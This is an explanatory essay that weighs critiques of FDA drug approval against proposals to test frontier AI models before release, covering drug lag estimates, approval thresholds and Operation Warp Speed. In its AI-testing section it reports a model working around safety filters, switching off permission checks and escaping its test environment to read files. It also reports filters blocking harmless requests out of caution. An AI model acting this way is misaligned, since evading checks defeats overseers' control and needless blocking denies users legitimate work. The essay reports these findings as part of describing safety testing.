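# Abundance critiques of drug approval and what they imply for testing AI models before release

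## What is checked before a drug or an AI model is released?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. A company must first test its drug in the laboratory and then on people, and give the FDA the results. Some economists and writers argue that this system causes more deaths than it prevents, because patients die waiting for useful drugs to be approved. Since at least 2023, Americans have also debated whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time, should be tested before developers release them, and whether the government should have the power to forbid a release. Supporters of these measures cite the FDA as an example to follow, and opponents cite it as a warning.

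### How a drug reaches the market

Drug developers begin with laboratory tests, traditionally on animals. Animal results are a weak guide to how a drug will affect people. The FDA estimates that more than 90 percent of drugs that clear animal studies fail to win approval, often because human trials reveal a problem with safety or efficacy (whether the drug does what its maker says it does). Congress confirmed in December 2022 that companies may submit evidence from other methods in place of animal studies, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

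Before testing a drug in people, the developer files an application with toxicity data, manufacturing details and a plan for each trial. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to object. They rarely do, and more often send comments on how to improve the trial. The human trials come in three phases, and *Step 3*, an FDA guide for the public, gives typical figures for them.

| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers look for | Share of drugs that move on |
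|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | A tolerable dose and acute side effects | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more side effects | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug works, and rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column shows that 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase I get through all three phases. The phases take very roughly two to six and a half years if run back to back.

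Only then does the developer file a new drug application, which contains every study of the drug and a proposed label. Reviewers take 6 to 10 months to assess a complete application, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. A medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal data, and inspectors check trial sites for invented or withheld results. A senior official makes the decision, in some cases after a public meeting of outside experts. The review is therefore much shorter than the testing that precedes it. In *An FDA for AI?*, a Harvard paper on whether drug-style regulation would suit AI, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) say that the main cost of gatekeeping is also in the experiments before the decision.

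The amount of evidence the FDA expects has recently changed. The law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled studies, which the FDA usually took to mean two such trials. In February 2026, two senior officials announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that some former officials were uneasy about the change. Draft guidance followed in June. *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that a less persuasive trial needs stronger confirmatory evidence, and that a drug shown to be effective in one trial may still need another to settle questions about safety.

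The FDA continues to check drugs after approving them. It often requires further studies, collects reports of side effects, and can change a drug's label or take it off the market. But it has less leverage over companies by then, because they already have the approval they wanted. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count of the follow-up studies that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed 26 of the 85 studies.

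Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a short history published by the FDA, traces the main parts of this system to two disasters. In 1937, an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed over 100 people. Congress passed a law the next year that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. If a company heard nothing within 60 days, it could go ahead, a kind of rule called deemed approval. After thalidomide, a sedative popular in Europe, caused severe birth defects, a 1962 law also required companies to prove efficacy and to wait for the FDA's explicit consent, which ended the 60-day default.

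### How a developer tests an AI model

Developers train AI models on large amounts of data instead of programming each ability, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do. Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release, whether or not anyone has the power to block that release. Developers usually report the results in a system card, a long technical document about the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers the main kinds of test.

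Capability tests measure what the model could do if misused. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the new model had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Other tests measured how well the model could find and exploit software flaws, and how much it could speed up AI research. The closest equivalent to a clinical trial is an uplift trial, in which researchers compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. Another Anthropic system card lists such a trial on a virology protocol.

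In red teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model behave harmfully. The same card lists red teaming by experts and a further round with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models.

Developers also check the safeguards around a model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model under two sets of restrictions. Fable, which anyone can use, has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Testers try to get around the filters and count how often the filters block something harmless. Finally, developers test what the model does of its own accord. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored during internal use by its staff, Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or switching off permission checks to finish a task. An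 outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it.

Anthropic ran most of these tests itself. It also brought in outside evaluators, including the research group METR, and considered their findings, but it made the launch decision itself. The company can also decide against general release, as it did with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.

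The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and its staff agree with the manufacturer on which outcomes will count as success. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours stricter regulation, points out that red teamers look only for an AI model's risks and that companies choose their own measures.

### What "FDA for AI" runs together

People who call for an "FDA for AI" may mean testing, publication of the results, an outside audit, or a government veto over release. Drug approval more or less combines all four, but AI developers and governments can adopt some without the others. A developer can test a model and keep the results to itself, or publish them without letting anyone check them. Outsiders can examine a developer's work without having a say over release. For instance, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute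 Simula, reviewed how open and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, without testing the models. A government can also compel disclosure without having a veto. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required some developers to report certain test results to the government but not to wait for its approval. Other proposals do combine these measures. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommends mandatory documentation, third-party audits, and an approval requirement before a model goes on the market.

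A regime in which the regulator has a veto is called approval regulation. Under Carpenter and Ezell's definition, the regulator requires a firm to test before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Both the test and the decision are necessary, because testing is only disclosure if nobody acts on the results, and a licence that doesn't depend on a test is only a barrier to entry.

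When a regulator requires tests and can block a product based on the results, it probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A drug company also expects to bring the agency new products for years, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms. Carpenter and Ezell are much less sure that frontier AI meets the conditions such a regime needs. But their definition helps clarify the dispute, since most complaints about the FDA concern the veto and the years of trials it compels. Someone could agree with all of these complaints without objecting to a rule that developers publish their test results.

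### Two ways to be wrong

A gatekeeper can make two errors: wrongful approval, which lets through something harmful, and wrongful delay, which holds back something beneficial, temporarily or permanently.

Thalidomide in Europe is the standard example of wrongful approval. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had concerns about the drug and the agency never approved it, although its sponsor had already sent samples to thousands of American doctors. Wrongful approval also includes approving drugs that don't work. When the FDA reviewed the drugs that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only safety, it found about one-third of them ineffective. An ineffective drug does harm if people take it instead of one that works. In the 1930s, some diabetics rejected insulin in favour of Banbar, a remedy that contained milk sugar and horsetail.

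The harm from wrongful delay is harder to see. Suppose a drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, and the regulator asks for one more trial that takes eighteen months. If the drug works, 3,000 people die during the delay whom it would have saved. No doctor can identify them, because their deaths look like any others from the disease. Critics of the FDA use the term "invisible graveyard" for these people and for those who die because companies never developed the drugs they needed. The number of such deaths is disputed.

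With a given kind of test, a regulator can usually approve fewer harmful products only by holding back more useful ones, and vice versa. Better or faster tests can reduce both errors. AI developers face a similar choice on a smaller scale when they set their filters. Anthropic reported that it had found no critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but that the filters would continue to block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution".

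Drugs and AI models also differ in their externalities, which are effects on people who are not party to a transaction. Most of a drug's danger falls on the patient, who takes it hoping to benefit, but thalidomide injured children who had no say in the matter, and a vaccine also protects the recipient's neighbours. AI more often puts outsiders at risk. Anthropic's filters, for example, are meant to stop users from developing biological weapons or breaking into critical public infrastructure, either of which could harm people who have never heard of Claude. The AI Now Institute sees the same problem in ordinary commerce, where employers buy hiring software and its judgments affect applicants. The argument that patients should be free to take their own risks therefore does not apply to AI without changes.

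### Who the critics are

Many of the FDA's current critics belong to the abundance movement or are close to it. *Varieties of Abundance* (Teles, 2025) describes the movement's common aim as ending artificial scarcity in housing, energy, medicine and other areas by removing whatever holds back supply. Its supporters blame established interests that bend the rules in their own favour and a government that has lost the ability to do complicated things well. They disagree about much else. Teles, a political scientist, sorts them into six idealised types, two of which are relevant to drugs and AI.

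Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, the journalists who wrote *Abundance*, are liberals who want a more capable state. American Affairs notes their fondness for the New Deal and their wish for a much larger public research effort. In a public conversation about the book, Klein and Thompson (2025) argued that slow government is a choice, and Klein said that progressives "need to rediscover speed as a progressive value". Thompson praised Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that funded and sped up the Covid-19 vaccines. He objected to laws that mainly add procedure, but not to laws that set an outcome, such as a limit on tailpipe emissions.

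The market-minded wing, which Teles calls Abundance Dynamism, grew out of libertarianism. Its members see regulation as the main cause of slower progress and cite the FDA's caution as a chief example. They favour "permissionless innovation", the freedom to launch a product without asking first. They want the state to do far less than Klein and Thompson want it to, but to do the rest well, and they admire the high-status, largely uncorrupt civil services of Singapore and Denmark. There is a similar split between the political parties. According to The New Atlantis' *Will Anyone Vote for Abundance?*, many Democrats would cut the particular rules that obstruct their own goals, while Republicans tend to oppose regulation on principle.

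The two wings can therefore make the same complaint about the FDA for different reasons. A critic who thinks the agency is too slow wants a faster one, and might welcome quick, competent testing of AI models. Someone who objects to having to ask permission at all would object to a veto over AI releases for the same reason as a veto over drugs.

If someone believes that people die because the FDA is too cautious, must they also distrust mandatory testing of AI models? Or do harm to third parties and the chance of catastrophe make AI different enough from drugs that they can consistently support such testing?

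## How many lives does caution in drug approval cost, and how many does it save?

When an FDA official approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, newspapers report the injuries and Congress asks who let it through. There is usually no such outcry over a useful drug that is held back, because nobody can name the victims. *TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day*, a complaint by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute about the delay of a clot-dissolving drug, described the results of such delays as "practically invisible". Critics conclude that officials protect themselves by leaning towards delay, and that this causes the deaths known as the "invisible graveyard".

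There is some evidence for this account. Seidman (1977), in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes an FDA commissioner of the 1970s who complained that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history on a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals had been too frequent to count. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the pressure ran the other way, and told a Senate hearing that industry pressed the agency a thousand times harder than consumer groups did. Which pressure is stronger probably varies between drugs and officials. FDA staff told Seidman that one official with a deep suspicion of drug companies had held up heart drugs, and the agency approved no new cardiovascular drug between 1968 and 1972.

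Caution can also prevent a drug from existing, because a company won't develop one unless it expects to earn back the cost of the trials. According to Seidman, the company Parke-Davis sent the FDA a 27-page application for a drug in 1938, a 12,370-page one for a contraceptive in 1962, and one of about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024), a statistical paper on how approval rules affect companies' choices, cites a median cost of $48 million for a pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval depends. It also cites an estimate of $255 million for the average phase III trial. Drugs for rare diseases are the least likely to recover these costs.

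### The beta-blocker sum

Critics usually estimate the deaths from a delay by multiplying the number of patients who could take the drug each year, the deaths it would prevent per patient, and the years of delay. For example, if 200,000 people a year survived a heart attack and a drug would prevent 4 deaths among every 100 of them, it would save 8,000 lives a year, so a two-year delay would lead to 16,000 deaths.

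The usual example of deaths from slow approval is beta blockers, a family of heart drugs. The dates here come from *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985). The FDA approved the first American beta blocker, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Britain did. In November 1981 it approved another, timolol, for a new use, preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that this would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. At that rate, roughly 3,800 to 5,800 people died in the seven months between publication of the decisive trial and approval. Some clinical evidence that beta blockers prevented second heart attacks already existed in 1974. Counting from then, the delay was seven years and the estimate rises to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

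Popular accounts confuse these dates. The Patriot Post (2018) says the FDA approved its first beta blocker in 1981, thirteen years late, and estimates that the delay caused up to 100,000 deaths, assuming the drug would have saved 17,000 lives a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that the FDA's estimate at the time was 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. In *The Invisible Graveyard*, Pandolfi attributes about 30,000 deaths to the three years by which the United States trailed Britain. He seems to apply the benefit for second heart attacks to the 1960s, before there was evidence for it.

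Even Gieringer's version overstates the harm done by the FDA. Propranolol was sold in the United States the whole time, and doctors could legally prescribe it to heart attack survivors. Gieringer replies that doctors are reluctant to prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, and that companies could not advertise it for that use. That is fair, but the estimate also assumes that every eligible patient starts taking a drug on the day it is approved. Drugs for high blood pressure spread far more slowly. The first ones arrived in the 1950s, but a national survey in 1960–62 found that only 12 percent of people with high blood pressure had it under control through treatment. The share reached 45 percent after a public education campaign in the early 1970s. So the FDA's review of timolol probably led to a few thousand deaths at most. The estimate reaches tens of thousands only if the agency should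 have acted on the evidence from 1974.

The delay in beta blockers also spared some Americans from harm. In 1973, critics listed practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain, among the drugs Americans were missing. It later injured about 1,000 British patients, around 100 of them severely, and doctors recognised the problem only after patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years. The FDA deserves little credit for keeping practolol out of the US, since nobody had asked it to approve the drug.

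### The 1962 law and the drug lag

People can pick a single drug that supports their case, so economists have tried to measure the effects of the whole system. In the best-known attempt, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman asked whether the 1962 law requiring proof of efficacy had been worth its cost to consumers. Companies introduced about 42 entirely new compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors, and the number of compounds already available. The model predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 a year, and he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

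Losing those drugs might have been a good thing if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if false claims had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have bought less of each new drug as they learned what it was worth, but sales hardly fell. He also noted that the American Medical Association judged 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 doubtful or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70, a difference just short of statistical significance. Peltzman estimated that consumers lost $300–400 million a year from the missing drugs and another $50 million from higher prices due to weaker competition. The law saved them at most $139 million that they would have wasted on bad drugs, or $56 million if they learned from experience. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases.

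These figures are in dollars, and the analysis leaves out unusually dangerous and unusually beneficial drugs. Peltzman covered those drugs in a longer study, which Seidman calls highly speculative. Peltzman concluded in that study that the country would probably do better to accept a higher risk of another thalidomide in return for faster breakthroughs.

The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. Its witnesses said that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962, and that truly important drugs had kept arriving at a steady rate for 22 years. Peltzman's model does account for the earlier decline. He objected that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and said that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one valuable drug Americans lacked, and argued that a drug's sales do not show its medical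 worth. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on Peltzman's article in the same journal, and Gieringer notes that critics disputed Peltzman's economic methods.

Gieringer, who opposed mandatory approval, thought a more important objection was that new drugs also became rarer in other countries, perhaps because thalidomide had made companies and the public more careful everywhere. Peltzman had a partial answer, since Britain's output of new drugs fell much less than America's. The United States introduced 1.13 new compounds for every British one in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71.

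Peltzman's evidence on useless drugs is also incomplete, because he examined only new compounds. He left out about 300 other new products a year, most of them combinations of existing drugs, which the American Medical Association criticised heavily. The FDA later reviewed drugs from 1938–62, including ones that were not new compounds, and found about a third of them ineffective. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated how much money the law saved.

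Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, would not say which drugs Americans were missing. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 to measure the drug lag, which is how much later a drug reaches patients in one country than in another. According to Seidman, he reviewed the medical evidence on most of the drugs that only one country had, and surveyed doctors in both. British doctors thought the drugs missing from America were important, while most American doctors had never heard of them. Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by its caution. By his estimate, according to Econlib, more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe sedatives because nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, reached the United States five years after it reached Britain.

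The FDA took Wardell more seriously than Peltzman because he argued from medical evidence. In 1973, FDA officials had testified that Americans lacked no significant drug of proven safety and effectiveness. The head of the agency's drug bureau retracted that claim in front of Senator Edward Kennedy the following year, and Wardell testified that the agency had improved markedly. Some lag remained, though. Gieringer cites a later government audit of five foreign countries, four of which approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States.

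### Gieringer's count of lives

Gieringer tried to estimate the total number of deaths caused by delays in drug approval. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in American death rates from eleven diseases between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. He concluded that the drugs had led to 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people, mostly from high blood pressure and stroke. Over 27 years, that is an improvement of about 2 to 4 per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year later, roughly 3,700 to 7,600 more people would have died each year. The FDA was then taking an average of 8 to 19 months to approve important drugs, depending on the source, so he estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade.

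To estimate the benefit, Gieringer listed the major drug accidents worldwide between 1950 and 1980. If Americans had suffered them at the same rate as people in other developed countries, another 1,000 would have died and 8,000 would have had disabling injuries. He allowed for 5,000 casualties a decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

Gieringer measures the FDA's harms and benefits against different alternatives. He blames the FDA for all the time it took to approve a drug, as if the alternative were no review, but credits it only with avoiding accidents that happened in other countries, which also had regulators. With no review, patients would get drugs sooner than in any of those countries and would probably suffer more accidents. He also acknowledges that most of the lives in his estimate were saved by drugs from before 1962, when delays were short. On the other hand, he counts only deaths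 as harms of review, and leaves out drugs that companies never developed. His figures are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Faster review in the 1990s

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in exchange for meeting review deadlines, which let economists study the effects of faster review at the same agency. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that patients gained 180,000 to 310,000 life-years from getting drugs sooner and lost no more than about 56,000 to unsafe drugs. The paper calls the estimated loss an extreme upper bound because it blames faster review for every drug withdrawn since the fees began and assumes that those drugs helped nobody.

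Philipson and his co-authors published their method and results in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). In a separate paper, Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster review at $18–31 billion and the cost in safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. With the lowest gain and the highest cost, the net gain is only $1.4 billion. It could be much smaller than estimated if Philipson and his co-authors undercounted injuries from withdrawn drugs, especially Vioxx, a painkiller that turned out to cause heart attacks.

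Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, looked for harm from the deadlines themselves. He, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures in 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after the corrections, 15 percent of the 88 near-deadline drugs later received the most serious type of safety warning or left the market, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. It gives the original figures as 14 and 3 percent.

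That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few drugs would change the result. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis and again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that those drugs had more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the later analysis also contained data errors and ignored obvious differences between the drugs. With cleaner data and more controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer. Even if the link is real, it may be due more to rushing before a deadline than to fast review, and an agency with enough reviewers could finish sooner without rushing.

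### Cancer trials that companies don't run

Delayed drugs are easier to study than drugs that never reach the market, because a delayed drug has an approval date. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams found a way to study the missing drugs. To show that a cancer drug prolongs life, a company has to wait for some of the patients in its trial to die. This can be quick for late-stage cancers, but it may take many years for early-stage cancers or prevention. The patent runs out on a fixed date, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition.

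Budish and his co-authors found that private research is skewed towards cancers with short trials. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Underinvestment in Long-Term Cancer Research* reports their estimate that this skew led to the loss of 890,000 life-years among people diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone. That is several times the total gain Philipson and colleagues attributed to faster review.

The FDA's caution does not account for the whole amount. The paper offers two explanations for the skew, corporate short-termism and the fixed patent term. The American Economic Association's *Long clinical trials may skew the research agenda for drug companies* describes the problem in the same way. Two of the three remedies the economists analyse, research subsidies and changes to patents, would not change the standard of proof. The third is to accept surrogate endpoints, which are early signs, such as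 a biomarker, that stand in for survival. This would shorten trials, but the FDA would more often approve drugs that do not help patients live longer.

### How much proof should a drug need?

Researchers usually design a trial so that a drug with no effect would pass only 2.5 percent of the time. The threshold is the same for pancreatic cancer as for a mild illness. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which threshold would do the least harm for each disease. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a probability to each state of the world and a level of harm to each mistake, then chooses the rule with the lowest expected harm. The details below come from a working paper with the same title by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015).

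The analysis assumes each drug has an even chance of working. If the FDA approves a useless drug, patients suffer its side effects. That harm is set at 0.07 per patient for every drug, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death, based on national data on harm from medical treatment. If the FDA rejects a drug that works, patients are left with the disease, so the harm depends on how severe the disease is. Severity is calculated by adding the deaths the disease causes in a year to the years people live with disability because of it, weighted by how bad the disability is, and dividing the total by the number of people affected. The severity of pancreatic cancer is 0.71, and that of prostate cancer is 0.05.

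A trial produces a score that averages 0 for a useless drug and some higher number, *d*, for one that works. Chance moves the score up or down with a standard deviation of 1. The FDA approves the drug if the score is above a bar, λ, so the expected harm per patient after the trial is

½ × 0.07 × (chance that a useless drug clears λ) + ½ × severity × (chance that a working drug misses λ)

Raising the bar makes the first term smaller and the second larger. For a trial of a given size, calculus puts the minimum at

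λ = *d*/2 − ln(severity ÷ 0.07) ÷ *d*

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the bar lies halfway between the average scores of useless and working drugs. The deadlier the disease, the lower the bar should be. A larger trial separates working drugs from useless ones better, which raises *d*, but it also keeps a working drug from patients for longer, so the model adds a penalty for each participant.

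For pancreatic cancer, the best trial has 1,027 patients in each arm, which makes *d* about 2.83. The disease does about ten times as much harm as the side effects, so the approval threshold λ is about 0.6, compared with the conventional 1.96, and a useless drug would pass roughly 28 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, the side effects do slightly more harm than the disease. The best trial has 2,414 patients in each arm, λ is about 2.25, and a useless drug would pass 1.2 percent of the time.

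| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Best threshold (chance that a useless drug passes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

In a trial of the same size for pancreatic cancer, one of the deadliest diseases, the conventional bar would reject a working drug 19 percent of the time, and the lower bar about 1 percent. Lowering the bar reduces the expected harm from about 69 to about 14 per 1,000 patients, in units where a year of total disability counts the same as a death. The usual 2.5 percent limit on the chance of approving an ineffective drug was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo studied and too lax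 for 5, including diabetes, breast cancer and prostate cancer. These are common conditions, and existing treatments already keep the average harm to each patient fairly low, so approving a useless drug with side effects is a bigger worry than rejecting one that works. The 2019 version of the paper puts the best limit at 23.9–27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

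The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If only three in ten drugs that reach a final trial work, and the trial size stays the same, the threshold for pancreatic cancer falls from 28 percent to about 18. The comparison with 2.5 percent also understates how strict the FDA used to be. Where it required two successful trials, a useless drug would get through only about once in 1,600 attempts, which is stricter than the model recommends even for prostate cancer.

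The model also leaves out how companies would react to a looser threshold. Suppose a company knows its drug is useless, and a trial costs $200 million, the figure used in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*. If the drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing, the company can expect to profit from the trial only if approval would be worth more than $8 billion. If the chance is 28 percent, approval would need to be worth only about $700 million. A looser threshold might therefore attract more bad drugs, especially where the profits are large. The same paper suggests the FDA might consider loosening its threshold for less lucrative drugs.

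*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) reports that FDA draft guidance from January 2026 lets companies, with the agency's agreement, use some Bayesian trial designs that are not tied to the usual false-positive rate.

### What the caution buys

The FDA's defenders usually start with thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Gieringer estimates that FDA approval would have led to another 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the United States. The drug's sponsor sent American doctors 2.5 million tablets as samples. Seidman reports that about 20,000 patients took them, and that ten women who did so early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

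Critics say the United States escaped the thalidomide disaster by luck. The Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when the news broke and might have approved it. More testing might not have helped, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the defects. The critics are probably right about the tests, but the delay was still useful because it gave time for reports of injuries to arrive from Europe. Delay only helps in this way if other countries approve the drug first. Gieringer argues that if every regulator had waited, the United States might have been the one to discover the problem.

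Thalidomide was one of the three largest drug disasters on Gieringer's list. Another was clioquinol, a diarrhoea medicine linked to nerve damage in about 11,000 Japanese patients, and he thinks an FDA-style review could have prevented that disaster. The third was a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere. No trial would have revealed the danger, because it came from overuse that doctors never saw in the clinic.

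Trials also miss rare reactions. Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic, killed one patient in every 25,000 to 50,000. A trial that gave it to 3,000 people would have had only a 6 to 11 percent chance of including at least one such death. So some harmful drugs reach patients whatever the FDA does, and regulators find out afterwards. Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved on a faster track, killed 11 Americans before its withdrawal in 1982. More testing would have caught only some of these cases, though defenders see them as a reason for it.

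Other drugs stay on the market without proof that they help. The FDA grants some drugs accelerated approval based on surrogate endpoints and expects companies to confirm the benefit later. In *A Different Approach to the Overall Survival Conversation*, Saintibert, Andersen and colleagues note that some cancer drugs then win regular approval without a statistically significant gain in survival. The researchers, several of whom work in the drug industry, argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the drug has failed. A trial can be too small to show a real benefit, but patients still don't know whether the drug prolongs life.

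Another defence of mandatory trials is that they produce knowledge nobody would otherwise pay for. Patients rely on doctors to choose their drugs, and doctors rely largely on what manufacturers tell them. A doctor can't learn much about a drug from individual patients, since some would have recovered without it. Seidman reports that companies made bolder claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where regulation was looser.

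Peltzman accepted that this argument had merit. A reliable evaluation of a drug is useful even to people who did not pay for it, so a private evaluator would struggle to sell one. If drug companies paid instead, doctors would doubt the result. Peltzman reasoned that if the 1962 law had solved this problem well enough, doctors would have trusted new drugs more and companies would have introduced more of them, but companies introduced far fewer. This is decent evidence that the costs to companies outweighed any gain in trust, but it does not measure what the knowledge gained from testing was worth to patients. Critics also depend on that knowledge, because without a controlled trial nobody could have estimated that timolol would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year.

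Gieringer wanted the FDA to keep evaluating drugs but lose its power to block them. Companies could sell unapproved drugs with the warning "NOT FDA APPROVED", and patients could decide whether to take the risk. But a company that can already sell its drug has less reason to pay for a trial, and patients who can buy it have less reason to join one and risk getting a placebo. Companies already tend to leave promised follow-up studies unfinished once they have an approval, which supports this concern.

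### How far apart the estimates are

Researchers have measured the costs and benefits in different units, but their ratios can be compared.

| Study | Change | Cost of more caution | Harm avoided | Ratio of cost to harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | 1962 law, per year | $350–450 million | $56–139 million | 2.5 to 8 |
| Gieringer | FDA approval time, per decade | 21,000–120,000 deaths | 5,000–10,000 deaths and injuries | 2 to 24 |
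| Philipson and colleagues | Slower review, before user fees | 180,000–310,000 life-years | At most 56,000 life-years | At least 3 |
| Philipson and Sun | Slower review, before user fees | $18–31 billion | At most $5.6–16.6 billion | At least 1.1 |

All four point in the same direction, although most of these economists began as critics of the FDA or used similar methods. Pandolfi writes that up to four people die because of caution for each one it saves. Gieringer gives the same ratio for Peltzman's results, but those were measured in dollars rather than lives.

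The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the critics' case. During the decades studied, the FDA could probably have saved lives by moving somewhat faster, especially on drugs for deadly diseases with no good treatment. Gieringer's range works out at 2,100 to 12,000 deaths a year, but there are good reasons to doubt either end. The range also describes an older agency with longer delays, so it isn't an estimate of today's toll. For milder diseases, the Bayesian analysis suggests that the usual threshold for approval may be too low.

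These studies compare more caution with less, so none of them shows what would happen if the FDA lost its veto. The largest effects may also be the hardest to count. Some useful drugs were never developed because their trials would have cost too much. Companies presumably also abandoned some useless or dangerous drugs because they knew the FDA would ask for proof, and we can't identify the patients who would have taken them any more than we can identify those in the invisible graveyard.

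## What did Operation Warp Speed speed up, and what does it prove?

Operation Warp Speed was a US government programme that funded and coordinated work on Covid-19 vaccines and bought doses in 2020 and early 2021. A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more to develop, but Americans began receiving the first Covid-19 vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Critics of the FDA often cite this as proof that drug approval could be much faster. Whether they are right depends on which steps became faster, because FDA review is only one part of developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine.

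### Six vaccines at once

The government announced the programme on May 15, 2020. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), gives its goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccines, with the first available by January 2021. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues report in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond COVID Vaccines?* that most accounts put the programme's cost at $18 billion, though some officials who worked on it put the total at $26–30 billion.

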